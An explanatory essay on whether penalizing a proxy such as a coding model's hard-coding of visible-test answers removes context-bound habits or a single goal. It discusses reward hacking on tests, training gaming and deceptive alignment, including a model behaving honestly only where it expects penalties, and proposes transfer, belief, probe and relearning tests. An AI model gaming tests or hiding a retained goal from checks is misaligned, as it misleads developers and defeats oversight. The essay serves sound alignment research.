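# Experiments to tell context-bound habits from a single goal when training penalizes a proxy

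## What are the two views, and what is a penalized proxy?

Developers usually train a language model in stages. In pretraining, the model learns to predict text. Later stages shape how it behaves. In one of these, reinforcement learning, the model attempts a task, a check gives the attempt a number called the reward, and an algorithm adjusts the model to make high-reward behavior more likely. The reward rarely captures everything the developers want. If some other feature reliably accompanies high rewards, the model can come to pursue that feature instead. Developers who notice this often train the model again and give the unwanted behavior low rewards.

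Researchers disagree about what this second round of training does. Some think of a trained model as a collection of separate learned influences, each active in situations like those that strengthened it. A penalty should then mainly weaken the influence that was active when the penalty was applied. Others think that a capable model may have one goal behind its behavior in every situation. A penalty would then either correct that goal everywhere or leave it in place while the model behaves well wherever it expects penalties.

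### A coding model that learned to pass the visible tests

Suppose a company trains a model to write code. Each task includes a user's request and a few automatic tests that the model can read, and the reward is the share of tests its code passes. A user asks for a function that converts dates from one format to another, and the tests contain five dates. The model can write a general converter, or it can write a function that recognizes those five dates and returns stored answers. The second function earns the same reward but is useless to the user. Over thousands of tasks, the model learns to pass the visible tests rather than do what the user asked.

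The developers discover the trick when the model writes short standalone functions (context A). There they add hidden tests and give low reward to code with hard-coded answers. They do nothing about context B, fixing bugs in large existing programs, where the same model adds a special case for the one input a failing test uses and leaves the bug in place. The company is invented, but developers have seen this kind of behavior in real coding models.

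The policy is the whole mapping from the model's inputs to the outputs it is likely to produce, and training adjusts this mapping. A context is a kind of situation. Contexts may differ in the task, the wording of the prompt, the available tools or the signs that someone is checking. A proxy is a feature or outcome that was correlated with reward in training and that the model came to pursue, though it is not what the developers wanted. Here the proxy is passing the visible tests. A proxy is penalized when later training gives low reward for pursuing it or uses corrected examples to discourage it. Training gaming means behaving in the way training rewards because the model expects this to serve a goal of its own. For example, the coding model would be training gaming if it wrote honest functions in context A so that the developers would not train away its goal of passing tests.

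Pursuing a proxy is different from pursuing reward. Alex Turner, in *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022), defines a "reward optimizer" as an agent that reliably prefers reward without completing the task to completing the task without reward. A coding model with the proxy described here would keep making tests pass even when nobody was scoring it, whereas a reward optimizer would stop trying to pass the tests as soon as it found another way to raise its score.

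### Many influences, each with its contexts

The contextual-reinforcement view comes mostly from Turner and Quintin Pope, who proposed it as an account of human values. Their basic unit is the shard, an influence on decisions that is formed by reinforcement and activated by particular contexts. CHAI's *The Shard Theory of Human Values* (2022), a notice from the research center where Turner was then a postdoc, gives one of their examples. A person sees a friend smile, and the brain's reward center activates. Credit assignment, the process that divides a reward among whatever produced it, then strengthens the thoughts that led to the reward, such as deciding to see the friend or telling a joke. Udell and Noosphere89, in a reference entry on shard theory, apply the same definition to artificial networks, saying that when a shard's circuits are reinforced, the shard becomes more likely to activate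 again on similar inputs.

This view rests on a claim about reward. Turner thinks reward is a tool for shaping an agent, not the goal the agent ends up with, although people often talk as though trained agents try to maximize it. He imagines a human who presses a reward button whenever an AI puts trash in a can. The network is probably processing the trash and the can just then, so the button press strengthens trash-related computations. The AI may later learn what the button does, but nothing in its history has given it a motive to press the button.

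One line of mathematics makes the claim more exact. Turner limits his essay to policy-gradient methods that work without a model of the environment, and the simplest of these, REINFORCE, changes the network after each attempt by

Δθ = α · (R − b) · ∇ log π(a | s)

where θ stands for the network's parameters, α for the step size, R for the reward, b for a baseline such as the average reward, and π(a | s) for the probability that the policy takes action a in situation s. The symbol ∇ denotes the gradient, the direction in parameter space that raises that probability fastest. Reward enters only as a multiplier. Above the baseline, the step makes a more likely in s; below it, the step makes a less likely in s. The network need not represent R anywhere. What the step does to behavior in some other situation depends on how much of the same machinery serves both.

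Turner originally wrote that reward reinforces the computations that came before it. In November 2022 he withdrew this as a general claim about policy gradients and wrote instead that reward upweights certain kinds of actions in certain kinds of situations. This matters for penalties because a developer who penalizes written-in answers in context A will make them rarer there if the training works, but can't tell from the update rule alone which internal computation has changed.

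Turner argues that selection for reward is equally selection for whatever accompanies reward, in reply to the objection that training selects for high reward and so should produce agents that want it. If an agent earns reward only by reaching a goal, and the goal is the only red object around, then training selects just as hard for reaching red objects. This also explains fairly well how proxies arise. *When is reward ever the optimization target* records that the writer Gwern disputes the general thesis and holds that reward is the target for a broad range of reinforcement-learning algorithms. *Disentangling Shard Theory into Atomic Claims* mentions two candidates, MuZero and EfficientZero, which seem to search for actions that they predict will lead to high value.

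That dispute doesn't settle the main question here, though. Someone could accept everything Turner says about reward and still believe that training gives a model a single goal other than reward.

On the contextual view, the coding model has learned several habits. When a short function comes with a list of expected outputs, it copies those outputs into the code. When a test fails in a large program, it patches the tested input. Each habit has its own cues and reward history. The habits are not isolated, because a network generalizes. *Disentangling Shard Theory into Atomic Claims* stresses that a computation can activate in many contexts similar to the original one. It also notes that if a developer replaces the reward with one that is always zero, under some algorithms the policy stops updating and the agent behaves as before. A habit can therefore persist after training stops rewarding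 it. The essay also argues that, for pure policy-gradient training, the notion of a shard is so broad that it is hard to derive non-obvious, falsifiable predictions from it. An experiment can count against the view only if "similar context" is defined in a measurable way.

### One goal behind the behavior

Evan Hubinger and his co-authors introduced much of the unified-goal view's vocabulary in *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (2019). They call a learning algorithm the base optimizer because it searches through possible parameters for ones that do well on an objective. The network it produces might also be an optimizer, searching through possible actions or plans for ones that serve an objective of its own. They call such a network a mesa-optimizer. They ask when learned algorithms will be optimizers and what objectives those optimizers will have, without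 assuming that every trained network has an objective. For the coding model, the learned objective might be a test report with no failures, and the tricks in contexts A and B would be two plans found by a single search.

In *Value Formation*, Thane Ruthenis explains step by step how such an objective could arise if training begins by strengthening local habits. The account starts close to the shard picture, with an agent that has many heuristics, each of which takes part of the agent's world model as input and recommends an action. The environment is too complex for fixed heuristics alone, so training also builds general-purpose search, a procedure that takes a description of a desired state and works out how to reach it.

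The search needs a target, and Ruthenis argues that training cannot simply supply the intended one. The agent may have no concept of that target. Giving the search full control would also discard the know-how in the heuristics, and training proceeds by small changes that each have to improve performance. So at first the heuristics direct the search. Over time the search examines the heuristics, infers what outcome each tends to produce, and begins to plan for those outcomes directly.

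Ruthenis calls the next step value compilation. If two of these contextual goals together keep a third quantity, further down the causal chain, near a steady value, the agent infers that this quantity was the purpose of both. It adopts the quantity as its goal and values the original two only as means. In the coding model, copying expected outputs and patching tested inputs both keep the test report clean, so a model that had compiled them would have a clean report as its goal. In a task where neither trick was available, it would look for another way to get a clean report, while a model with only the two habits would have no particular reason to.

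Ruthenis offers several reasons to expect this. An agent steered by whichever heuristic is active will work against its own earlier and later plans. Consulting a long list of contextual rules is slow. A broad goal still gives guidance in unfamiliar surroundings, where the old cues are missing. And training might build in a drive to unify the heuristics, because only their combination tracks the training objective well. Most of these are reasons why a compiled agent would perform better, but they don't show that training a language model produces one.

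The argument also allows for incomplete compilation. Goals with no common effect stay separate, and the agent trades them off against each other. The order in which the agent combines goals can change the result, and some heuristics may block compilation altogether. In Ruthenis's account, compilation happens while the agent thinks, and its parameters don't change until much further training writes the result into them. If so, a penalty might weaken one of the habits from which the agent infers its goal but leave enough of the others for it to infer the same goal again.

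### When a penalty corrects the goal, and when it teaches concealment

A penalty can affect a model with a single goal in two very different ways. Joe Carlsmith explains what might determine which one occurs in *Scheming AIs* (2023), a report on whether models might fake good behavior in training in order to gain power. In one of his scenarios, a model acquires a proxy goal that extends beyond the episode, the stretch of activity for which training scores it. What happens next depends largely on when the model gains situational awareness, which is roughly an understanding that it is a model in training and how that training works.

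If the goal forms before that understanding, training might remove it in the meantime, because the goal does not yet give the model a reason to hold back. When pursuing the proxy is penalized, such a model "will just go for it and get modified". If the goal lasts until the model understands its situation, or forms afterwards, it can begin to motivate training gaming.

This works only if the model's goal extends beyond its current task. A coding model whose goal is clean test reports across all its future work might gain by writing honest code today to protect that goal, but a model whose goal is only to pass the present tests gains nothing by doing so. Carlsmith considers the assumption that training produces such far-reaching goals one of the weaker parts of the classic story.

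He also doubts that developers can rely on early penalties. They may not think of every proxy they need to penalize. They also may not know when a model becomes situationally aware, and a capable model could be close to that point right after pretraining because it has absorbed so much general knowledge from text. For language models, the safe period may therefore be short or may have passed before reinforcement learning begins.

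Carlsmith also describes how training itself could create the concealment. Suppose the newly aware model has a proxy goal that earns less than full reward and gives it no motive for training gaming. Further training pushes it toward a goal that does earn full reward, and the nearest one might be a goal that makes the model play along for the sake of later gains. A penalty on the coding model could in principle change "pass these tests" into "pass tests for as long as possible". But Carlsmith points out that training follows gradients, so each small change along the way would have to raise reward, and it is unclear that a half-formed motive for training gaming would do so. A better understanding of what the developers wanted may be just as close to the model's current goal.

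### Mixed positions

"Contextual-reinforcement" and "unified-goal" are descriptive labels, and few of these authors fit either perfectly. Turner allows that a broad range of training tasks could reinforce reward-directed thinking, while each task-specific structure gets only narrow reinforcement. The same reasoning would apply to a proxy such as passing tests, which is rewarded in nearly every coding task. *Disentangling Shard Theory into Atomic Claims* describes a spectrum from agents that do the locally sensible thing to agents that search over plans, and speculates that competent planning could shrink the number of things an agent cares about as older heuristics become useless. In *Shard theory is it true for humans*, a commenter similarly suggests that shard theory is right about very basic systems and wonders whether larger ones develop higher-level goals.

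Richard Ngo's *Value systematization* (2023) discusses the transition, which he describes as an agent coming to represent its earlier values as special cases of a simpler and broader one. A preference for simplicity drives this process, and a preference for keeping existing values, which he calls conservatism, restrains it. Ngo finds this broadly compatible with shards, but adds that bargaining among them could leave some with almost no power. He also describes how values can become narrower. An AI that values resources in general, and then trains only where money is the sole resource, might end up valuing just money. By analogy, a coding model could lose a general interest in passing tests and keep that interest only for tasks where it is still rewarded.

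A commenter under Ngo's essay, apparently Ruthenis, reports having proposed a nearly identical model and "since updated away from it". The commenter objects that an agent that really values X, Y and Z has no clear reason to rewrite itself to value some W that summarizes them, since it could use W as a shortcut in planning and keep checking back against the originals. Ngo answers that the originals are often too vague to settle conflicts, so an agent that corrects confusions in its own thinking has a reason to revise them. Both sides rely mostly on examples from human moral life, and it is hard to say how much these reveal about a network trained on code. Still, the exchange suggests treating the two views as conditions that a model can be in, perhaps at different stages of its training. A model could plausibly move from the first toward the second as it gets better at planning.

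### Why the difference matters for a penalty

Suppose the penalty seems to work, and the share of functions in context A with hard-coded answers falls from 40% to 2% (these numbers are invented). If the model has separate habits, its behavior in context B may have barely changed, and the sensible remedy is to extend the penalty to more kinds of work. If the model had one goal and the penalty corrected it, its repairs in context B should also improve, even though training didn't include them.

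If the goal survived and the model is training gaming, the figure of 2 in 100 measures only how well the model recognizes where the developers check. It would keep patching tested inputs in context B as long as it expected no penalty there. More penalties like these could train it to tell checked work from unchecked work.

Separate habits and a concealed goal can both produce few tricks in A and many in B, so a developer can't tell them apart from those counts alone. Extending the penalty to B would probably reduce the tricks there too, but the drop would be equally consistent with a weakened habit and with a model that had learned to expect checks in B. To separate the two explanations, someone has to change what the model believes about penalties while keeping the task the same, or find evidence in something other than the model's ordinary behavior.

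## What does each view predict when a proxy is penalized?

People on both sides accept the same update rule for policy-gradient training, but they expect different results from a penalty because they disagree about which parameters produce the proxy behavior. A short calculation makes this disagreement precise and shows why one obvious experiment can't settle it.

### How a low reward makes an action rarer

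REINFORCE compares each reward with a baseline, so a penalty doesn't have to be a negative number. A reward of 0.3 works as a penalty if the model's attempts usually earn 0.8. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) calls this comparison with the average an advantage.

Each parameter moves in proportion to its influence on the action's probability. Suppose raising one parameter would make hard-coded answers much more likely, raising a second would make them slightly more likely, and raising a third would have no effect. After a penalized attempt, the algorithm lowers the first a lot, the second a little, and the third not at all. The update doesn't take into account what else these parameters do. One might matter only for short functions, while another might matter for all the code the model writes.

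Williams (1992), in *Simple Statistical Gradient-Following Algorithms for Connectionist Reinforcement Learning*, works this out for a single unit that outputs either 1 or 0. The unit adds up its weighted inputs and converts the sum into a probability P of producing a 1. After each trial, the weight on input j changes by

Δw_j = α · (r − r̄) · (y − P) · x_j

This is the REINFORCE update with r̄, a running estimate of the usual reward, as its baseline. The output is y, and x_j is the strength of input j. An output of 1 stands for hard-coding the answers. Suppose P is 0.88 and the step size α is 1. If the unit hard-codes and earns one point less than usual, every weight whose input was fully on falls by 0.12, and weights whose inputs were off don't change.

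The contextual-reinforcement view is plausible in large part because training on short functions doesn't change a weight tied to the cues of large programs. If the weight is tied to something present in both kinds of work, the training changes it, and the behavior changes in both.

If the unit writes honest code and earns one point more than usual, each active weight falls by 0.88, so a rare honest attempt can change the weights more than several penalized ones. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT), which trains a model to imitate given outputs, has a similar effect when those outputs are corrected examples. *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning* (2025), a thesis on how single updates change a network, shows that the push from such an example is the gap between the model's predicted probabilities and the desired answer. If the model gives honest code a probability of 12%, the gap is again 0.88.

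### A toy model

The following model is only an illustration, with invented numbers. It describes how strongly the coding model favors the proxy action in context c by the log-odds of that action, the natural logarithm of P/(1 − P). Log-odds of 0 mean 50%, and

z(c) = g + w(c) − b · p(c)

Here g is a goal that all contexts share, w(c) is a habit bound to context c, p(c) is the model's expected chance of a penalty in c, and b is the weight the model gives to that expectation (not the baseline b of the REINFORCE formula). Under the contextual view, most of the behavior comes from w. Under the unified-goal view, most of it comes from g, and the last term is also needed because a model that plans would hold back where it expects its plan to fail.

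Suppose the model's expected penalty starts at zero and z starts at 2 in both contexts, so 88% of actions are proxy actions. Developers then penalize the proxy in context A, short functions, until z(A) falls to −2, or 12% proxy actions. They do no training in context B, repairs to large programs. The effect in B depends on which term in z changed to produce the drop of 4 in A. The last column gives the transfer ratio, the change in log-odds in B divided by the change in A.

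| What training changed | Proxy actions in A | z(B) | Proxy actions in B | Transfer ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only the habit w(A), down by 4 | 12% | 2 | 88% | 0 |
| g and w(A), down by 2 each | 12% | 0 | 50% | 0.5 |
| Only the shared goal g, down by 4 | 12% | −2 | 12% | 1 |
| Only p(A), from 0 to 0.8, with b = 5 | 12% | 2 | 88% | 0 |
| p(A) and p(B), both from 0 to 0.8, with b = 5 | 12% | −2 | 12% | 1 |

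Log-odds are a better measure here than percentages because a percentage near 0 or 100 changes little even when the log-odds change a lot. If B had started at z = 6, or 99.8%, a drop of 2 would have left it at 98.2%. Someone comparing the percentages might conclude that nothing had carried over.

Williams's rule gives the even split in the second row when the shared input and the input for context A are equally strong. If the input for context A is three times as strong, its weight moves three times as far, and each unit of movement changes the sum three times as much. The habit then accounts for nine tenths of the change, and B ends at 83%. This range has no natural point that separates a habit from a goal.

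### Transfer as a matter of degree

The same reasoning works for a network with billions of parameters, provided the step is small. Write ∇z(A) for the list of numbers that says how sensitive the log-odds in A are to each parameter, and ∇z(B) for the same list in B. A penalty in A moves the parameters against ∇z(A), so that

Δz(B) / Δz(A) ≈ ⟨∇z(A), ∇z(B)⟩ / ‖∇z(A)‖²

The numerator is the inner product, found by multiplying the two sensitivities for each parameter and adding the results. The denominator is the inner product of ∇z(A) with itself. In the toy model with beliefs held fixed, the sensitivities to g, w(A) and w(B) are (1, 1, 0) in context A and (1, 0, 1) in context B, so the ratio is 1/2, as in the table. If the numerator is near zero, the proxy in A is context-bound for the purposes of this penalty. If the numerator is negative, penalizing the proxy in A makes the proxy more common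 in B.

*Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning* derives a more general version for networks that choose among many outputs, and illustrates it with handwritten digits. After one update on an image of a 4, the network became more likely to classify a 9 as a 4, while its output for a 0 barely changed. The thesis interprets the gradient product as the network's measure of similarity between inputs. This gives the contextual view a definition of "similar context" that a researcher can compute before applying the penalty. The measure may not match a person's idea of which tasks are similar, although it mostly did in the digit example.

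The formula describes only one small step, and according to the thesis, the terms it drops can matter over a long run. Adding up many steps also requires the relative influence of examples on each other to stay fairly stable. *Why Reinforcement Fine-Tuning Enables MLLMs Preserve Prior Knowledge Better* (2025) reports that earlier work found this to be roughly true when fine-tuning language models. It also proves that influence between two examples is symmetric in a single step. The transfer ratio can still differ by direction, because each context is divided by its own sensitivity. If A has the strong cue from the example above and B an ordinary one, a penalty in A transfers to B at a ratio of 0.1, but a penalty in B transfers to A at 0.5. Penalizing only one of the two contexts could therefore be misleading.

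Transfer also varies by degree in language models, although most of the measurements are of behavior that researchers taught rather than penalized. In *Is Persona Generalization Predictable?*, Mukherjee, Goel and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned five models to give unsafe or flattering answers in one domain and measured the same behavior in others. They transformed the rates with the probit function, which stretches the ends of the scale much as log-odds do. The results for each pair of domains then lay close to a straight line, whose slope plays nearly the same role as a transfer ratio.

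Changing the learning rate or the length of training mostly moved models along the line, but changing which layers were trained altered its slope. For unsafe advice transferring from medicine to home repairs, the slope was 0.63 when only the bottom three layers were trained and 0.37 when only the top three were. Flattery transferred at a slope near 1 in both cases. So the same behavior can be more or less context-bound depending on which layers are trained. The line was less reliable for predicting the unsafe behavior of a model left out of the fit, and the slope measured while a behavior is being learned might not hold when that behavior is penalized after it is well learned.

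In *The Persona Hierarchy Model*, Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2026) propose a split similar to the one between g and w(c). They propose that a model has a default persona that influences its behavior everywhere, and local personas brought out by particular system prompts, which are instructions placed before the conversation. They trained 120 models, covering four behaviors and 15 prompts in two base models. Behaviors learned under a prompt close to the default tended to spread to other prompts, while those learned under a distant prompt tended not to. The correlation between closeness and spread averaged 0.72 in one base model and 0.59 in the other.

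They also directly changed how far cheating spread to other prompts. When they trained Qwen3-4B to cheat on coding tests under the prompt "You are a helpful assistant", it cheated 69.5% of the time under other prompts. Adding a training term that preserved the model's original behavior without a system prompt reduced that rate to 10.7%, though cheating stayed at 74.2% under the training prompt. A penalty run with a similar term could produce a low transfer ratio even if the proxy had been fully shared beforehand, so tests of the two views would have to omit such terms or keep them constant.

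Learned behavior can also spread to text that nobody scores. In *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties* (2026), patterns that a reward model favored spread to most of a model's responses and to its reasoning, which the reward model did not explicitly evaluate. We would expect this spread if the same parameters help produce both the reasoning and the answer. Penalties added during training suppressed the patterns.

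### Why a local effect is ambiguous

In the toy model, a weakened habit is hard to tell from a concealed goal because B stays at 88% whether the penalty changes only w(A) or only p(A).

A broad effect has the same problem. B falls to 12% whether the penalty corrects the shared goal or the model keeps that goal but comes to expect penalties everywhere. The two branches of the unified-goal view, goal corrected and goal retained, can therefore predict the same figures in both contexts.

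*Conditional misalignment* (2026) shows that a near-zero rate of misaligned behavior can depend on the test setting. Some versions of GPT-4.1, fine-tuned on insecure code with an educational framing, showed almost no misaligned behavior on the standard questions. When the questions had a classroom-style framing like that of the training data, the behavior increased on some of them. GPT-4o models trained the same way showed no comparable increase. A learned link between the framing and the behavior would explain the GPT-4.1 result just as well as a hidden goal would.

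The gradient might favor a change in expectations. With b = 5, the log-odds in A are five times as sensitive to p(A) as to g or w(A). If all three could move freely, about 93% (25/27) of a plain gradient step's effect would come through p(A). That figure depends on how the toy model encodes the expectation and is not an estimate for a real network. A model might also infer from the prompt that a task has hidden tests, without any change to its parameters.

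Once the model behaves well in A, training puts less pressure on the goal. In the two-action model with fixed rewards, the average push per attempt is proportional to P(1 − P), so at 1% proxy actions it is about a tenth of what it was at 88%. If the expectation of a penalty changes early and reduces proxy actions to 1%, few attempts remain in which the penalty can change g.

Carlsmith examines a stronger version of this idea, the "crystallization hypothesis", which holds that a model's goals basically stop changing once it starts training-gaming. The model's goal already directs it toward high reward, so further training only makes it more capable. Carlsmith doubts this for goals that are mixed up with habits and skills. He imagines an altruist who agrees to stack bricks for a million years in return for money to give away, while a machine adjusts his brain after every brick. The altruist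 would probably end up caring about bricks. Carlsmith also reports an objection from Katja Grace. If many goals would motivate training-gaming equally well, the content of the goal no longer affects reward, so training could change a goal about paperclips into one about staples.

A retained goal might therefore have drifted by the end of the penalty phase. That makes the hypothesis harder to test, because a researcher could look for the original proxy, not find it, and miss a similar one that the model still pursues.

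### Three hypotheses and four tests

The toy model leaves three main hypotheses about the coding model. The separate-habits hypothesis is that the penalty weakened the habits active in A. The corrected-goal hypothesis is that the penalty changed a goal that was also active in B. The retained-goal hypothesis is that the model kept its goal and now predicts penalties in A.

Each can be tested in four ways. A transfer test measures the proxy in contexts where nobody penalized it. A belief test changes what the model expects about penalties while the task stays the same. A probe, which is a simple classifier trained to read a piece of information from the model's internal activations, would check for the proxy there. A relearning test rewards the proxy again and compares how much training the model needs with how much a model that never had the proxy would need.

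| Test | Separate habits | Corrected goal | Retained goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transfer to unpenalized contexts | The proxy falls in proportion to their similarity to A | The proxy falls wherever the goal had produced it | The proxy stays common where the model expects no penalty, even in tasks much like A |
| Model comes to believe that penalties in A have ended | Little change | Little change | The proxy returns in A |
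| Model comes to believe that penalties in B have begun | Little change | Little change, since the proxy is already rare | The proxy falls in B |
| Probe for pursuit of the proxy | Weaker in A, unchanged in B | Weaker in both | Present in both, including when the model writes honest code in A |
| Rewarding the proxy again in A | Recovers mainly in A, quickly if the old habit was only suppressed | Slow, and spreads to B as it recovers | Very fast, since the model needs only to learn that the penalty is gone |

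These predictions describe pure cases. A model with g = 1 and w(c) = 1 is a mixture from the start, and a penalty could weaken its goal, its habit and its willingness to be caught at the same time. The belief tests most directly distinguish a retained goal from the other cases. But a habit can respond to words such as "hidden tests" without any planning, so these tests work best when the belief changes while the wording of the task stays the same. Transfer tests likewise need contexts in which the kind of task and the expected penalty vary independently.

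A model whose goal has been corrected still represents what a visible test is, so a probe that finds this concept in its activations is weak evidence that the model aims to pass tests. Fast relearning can also happen without such a goal, if training weakened a habit but didn't remove it.

### Prohibitions and positive values

The toy model assumes that a penalty weakens something the trained model already has. The penalty could instead add a new rule that activates when the trained model is about to hard-code an answer and stops it from doing so. Turner considers such rules in *Positive values seem more robust and lasting than prohibitions* and expects them to be fragile.

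Turner's contrasting example is a baby who learns to drink juice in front of her. Later the juice is beside her, she turns toward it, and the reward strengthens turning. Eventually she learns to cross a room for it. Each thing she learns brings her into more situations where the juice shard is active and gets reinforced, so the shard grows into something that can plan. A shard against killing people doesn't grow this way. It blocks an action, perhaps gets a little reinforcement for avoiding a bad outcome, and stays "stubby". The agent still has other values that killing would make easier to satisfy, and in pursuing them it may find plans in which the killing is not salient enough to activate the prohibition. Turner concludes that developers should train an AI to want to protect people instead of training it not to kill them. He says this rests on his current guesses and intuitions.

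For the coding model, this would mean that the penalty had left the desire for passing tests in place and narrowly blocked one way of satisfying it. The model might stop writing lists of stored answers and start computing them in a roundabout way that the block does not cover. It would also relearn the penalized behavior quickly, since training would only have to remove the block. Both results would make it resemble a model with a retained goal, although it would have no expectation about penalties and no plan to avoid them.

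A reply to Turner argues that whether a value develops depends on how much the outcome varies with what the agent does. An agent that can easily avoid killing anyone gets the same result whatever it does, so there is nothing to reinforce. A positive value, such as one for juice, would stagnate too if the agent always carried a juice dispenser. Another reply adds that where it is very easy to kill someone by accident, a prohibition might have to develop into careful planning. Avoiding moldy food can likewise involve throwing things out, shopping and cooking. Turner's distinction may therefore partly reflect how often an environment gives an agent something to learn, and a penalty that the coding model meets in thousands of varied tasks could produce more than a stub.

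The replies also question whether penalties and rewards differ in principle, since adding a constant to every reward leaves the better action better. One response is that this holds for an agent that has found the best possible policy, whereas a network in training develops its policy by strengthening some circuits and weakening others. Policy-gradient methods that subtract an average reward strengthen the objection, because the constant cancels out of the update. In a choice between two actions, making the proxy rarer and making honest code more common are the same change. In a real model they differ, because lowering the probability of one trick does not determine what replaces it, while training on examples of honest repairs does.

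### Whether the old goal pulls the model back

DavidW (2023), in *Order Matters for Deceptive Alignment*, argues that the likelihood of deceptive alignment, in which a model behaves well in training to protect a different goal, depends on the order in which several basic properties develop. In the forum debate on that subject, one participant argued that learned pursuits tend to persist, which also applies to proxies. On this argument, a model comes to pursue X because doing so earned reward. Its later rewards come mostly from attempts at X, so the updates keep it pursuing X. Similarly, someone whose habits formed around eating apples will keep eating them unless an event "strongly and differentially" weakens that tendency, such as getting horribly sick from a bad one.

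Whether a penalty in context A also weakens pursuit of the proxy in context B depends on what else the model is learning. Suppose training continues in B, where the proxy still earns reward, while the penalty is applied in A. In the toy model, if the penalty and reward are equal in size, the first updates in A lower the shared goal g by as much as the updates in B raise it. So g stays the same, while w(A) falls and w(B) rises. This looks like two separate habits even if the model began with a single goal, so an experiment that leaves ordinary training running in B could create the pattern it was designed to detect.

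The argument from persistence is weaker for goals that reach beyond a single episode, because training gives no direct feedback on behavior beyond the episode. Another participant doubted that a learner that pursues the right thing within each episode would also learn to steer itself that way across episodes. Grace's objection also applies to a model that is already training gaming, since its rewards no longer depend on which long-term goal motivates its good behavior. The participant who proposed the argument meant it as a reason for optimism, assuming a well-chosen goal, but the mechanism would preserve an unwanted proxy just as well for as long as the proxy kept earning reward.

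## What do small reinforcement-learning agents show about goals that outlast their training stage?

It is hard to tell whether a language model's goal has survived later training, partly because nobody knows everything the model learned from its pretraining text. An agent that learns to navigate mazes starts from random parameters, and researchers can record every reward it receives. They can also train hundreds of these agents with different histories and compare them. But such an agent almost certainly can't reason about its own training, so experiments on it can show whether a goal is shared across contexts, but not whether a more capable system would hide one.

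### Coins, cheese and corners

Many of these set-ups go back to Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*. They trained an agent on a video game in which it had to get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin that was always at the right-hand end of the level. When they moved the coin, the agent generally ignored it and ran to the end. It still played well but pursued a proxy, a failure they call goal misgeneralization. Placing the coin at random in just 2% of the training levels greatly reduced the problem.

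In another experiment, an agent trained to reach a yellow line in a maze was offered a yellow gem and a red line, and it went for the gem 89% of the time. Ramanauskas and Şimşek, in *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning*, trained over 1,000 agents in a simplified version and concluded that the agents detect their goal through one arbitrary color channel of the image. A preference found in a single agent may therefore be an accident of that training run.

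### Does the cheese-seeking mouse have several goals?

Langosco and colleagues also trained agents, drawn as mice, to find cheese in mazes. *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (Mini, Grietzer and colleagues, 2023), a project Turner supervised, examined one of these networks. In training, the cheese had always been in the top-right 5×5 squares. When it was elsewhere, the mouse sometimes went to the cheese and sometimes headed for the top-right corner.

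The team used about 5,000 mazes in which the paths to the cheese and to the corner split at a fork. Three distances predicted whether the mouse would reach the cheese: cheese to corner, fork to cheese along the path, and fork to cheese in a straight line. Predictions based on them were right 82.4% of the time, compared with 71.4% for always guessing "cheese". The team concluded that the network has several goals, active in different situations.

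An agent with one goal that weighs cheese against effort would also respond to distance. An effect of straight-line distance is harder to explain that way, because the mouse has to walk the path. Yet *Understanding and controlling a maze-solving policy network*, a 2023 forum post by Mini, Grietzer, Turner and colleagues, found that straight-line distance improved the predictions even after accounting for path length. A commenter warned that correlated distances can give misleading results. When the team reran the analysis, the direction of the effect held up, but straight-line distance failed to help in some of the regressions on a second set of 10,000 runs, so the finding isn't entirely solid.

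Mini and colleagues also edited the network while it was running. About halfway through the network, 11 of 128 channels (grids of activations laid out like the maze) track where the cheese is. The team replaced these channels' activations with ones from another maze. When the other maze had its cheese in a different place, the most likely move at the fork changed in 40% of mazes, compared with 11% when the cheese was in the same place. Raising a single activation out of 32,768 often drew the mouse to the matching part of the maze. Moving the real cheese steered the mouse better than any of these edits, so the network probably has other cheese-seeking mechanisms that the team didn't find.

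They then computed a "cheese vector", the difference between the network's activations with and without cheese in the maze. Subtracting it made the mouse much less likely to go for the cheese, though adding it had no effect. Adding a similar vector for the corner drew the mouse there, but subtracting it did not keep the mouse away. The two edits that worked did not interfere with each other when combined, as one would expect if cheese-seeking and corner-seeking are at least partly separate.

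Commenters on the forum post disputed what the edits had changed. One asked why a channel that tracks the cheese should count as part of the mouse's motivation, when it might only encode a belief about where the cheese is. One of the researchers replied that "motivation" is shorthand for whatever circuitry attracts the mouse to a place, so the signal for that place is part of it. Another commenter thought that subtracting the cheese vector stops the mouse from seeing the cheese. The researchers had considered this too. The edited mouse behaved as it did with no cheese present in some mazes, but not in others. If the edits only change where the mouse takes the cheese to be, they are compatible with a single goal.

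Later work hasn't settled this. According to *Localizing goal misgeneralization in a maze solving policy*, many channels in the last convolutional layer of the same network amount to directions such as "go up". They lead to the cheese when it is in the trained region and often to the corner when it isn't. Different components favor one or the other, and the larger total determines where the agent goes. A commenter on that work saw this as a fairly direct picture of shards.

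Another agent, which collects three keys and a gem, seems to work differently. *How does an agent with multiple goals choose a target*, a summary of a master's thesis at the University of Cape Town, reports that the agent uses the same channels for all four targets and that their activation level indicates which one it is pursuing. The unedited agent took the blue key first 93% of the time. Adding one constant to every activation in a layer made it take the green key first up to 94% of the time. If several targets share channels like this, a penalty on one could easily affect the others.

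### Training agents on one goal and then another

These studies mostly examine one trained agent and try to infer its goal. Brown and Young (2026) instead varied the training history in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*. Their agents move through 8×8 mazes toward an object with a color and a shape, such as a red cross. Reaching the goal earns 1 point, every other step loses 0.1, and each training stage lasts 3 million steps.

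Three colors and four shapes gave 12 possible goals, and the researchers trained one agent on each. They then copied each agent eight times and trained each copy on a different second goal, which produced 96 two-stage agents and 108 agents in all. For their modeling, they added 190 agents whose mazes had also contained a distractor, an object that gave no reward, for a total of 298.

The researchers tested what goals each agent had learned by putting it in mazes with two objects and counting how often it reached each one first. The 24 objects, some with colors or shapes that had never been a goal, made 276 possible pairs. Each agent had 100 attempts at each pair.

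Training didn't teach the agents how to choose between two unfamiliar objects, so their choices could have been erratic. To test for consistency, Brown and Young gave each object a score, with the difference between two scores setting the odds of choosing one over the other. They fitted the scores on three quarters of each agent's pairs and used them to predict the rest. Excluding near-ties, the scores correctly predicted which object the agent chose more often in 89.73% of the held-out pairs, averaged over agents.

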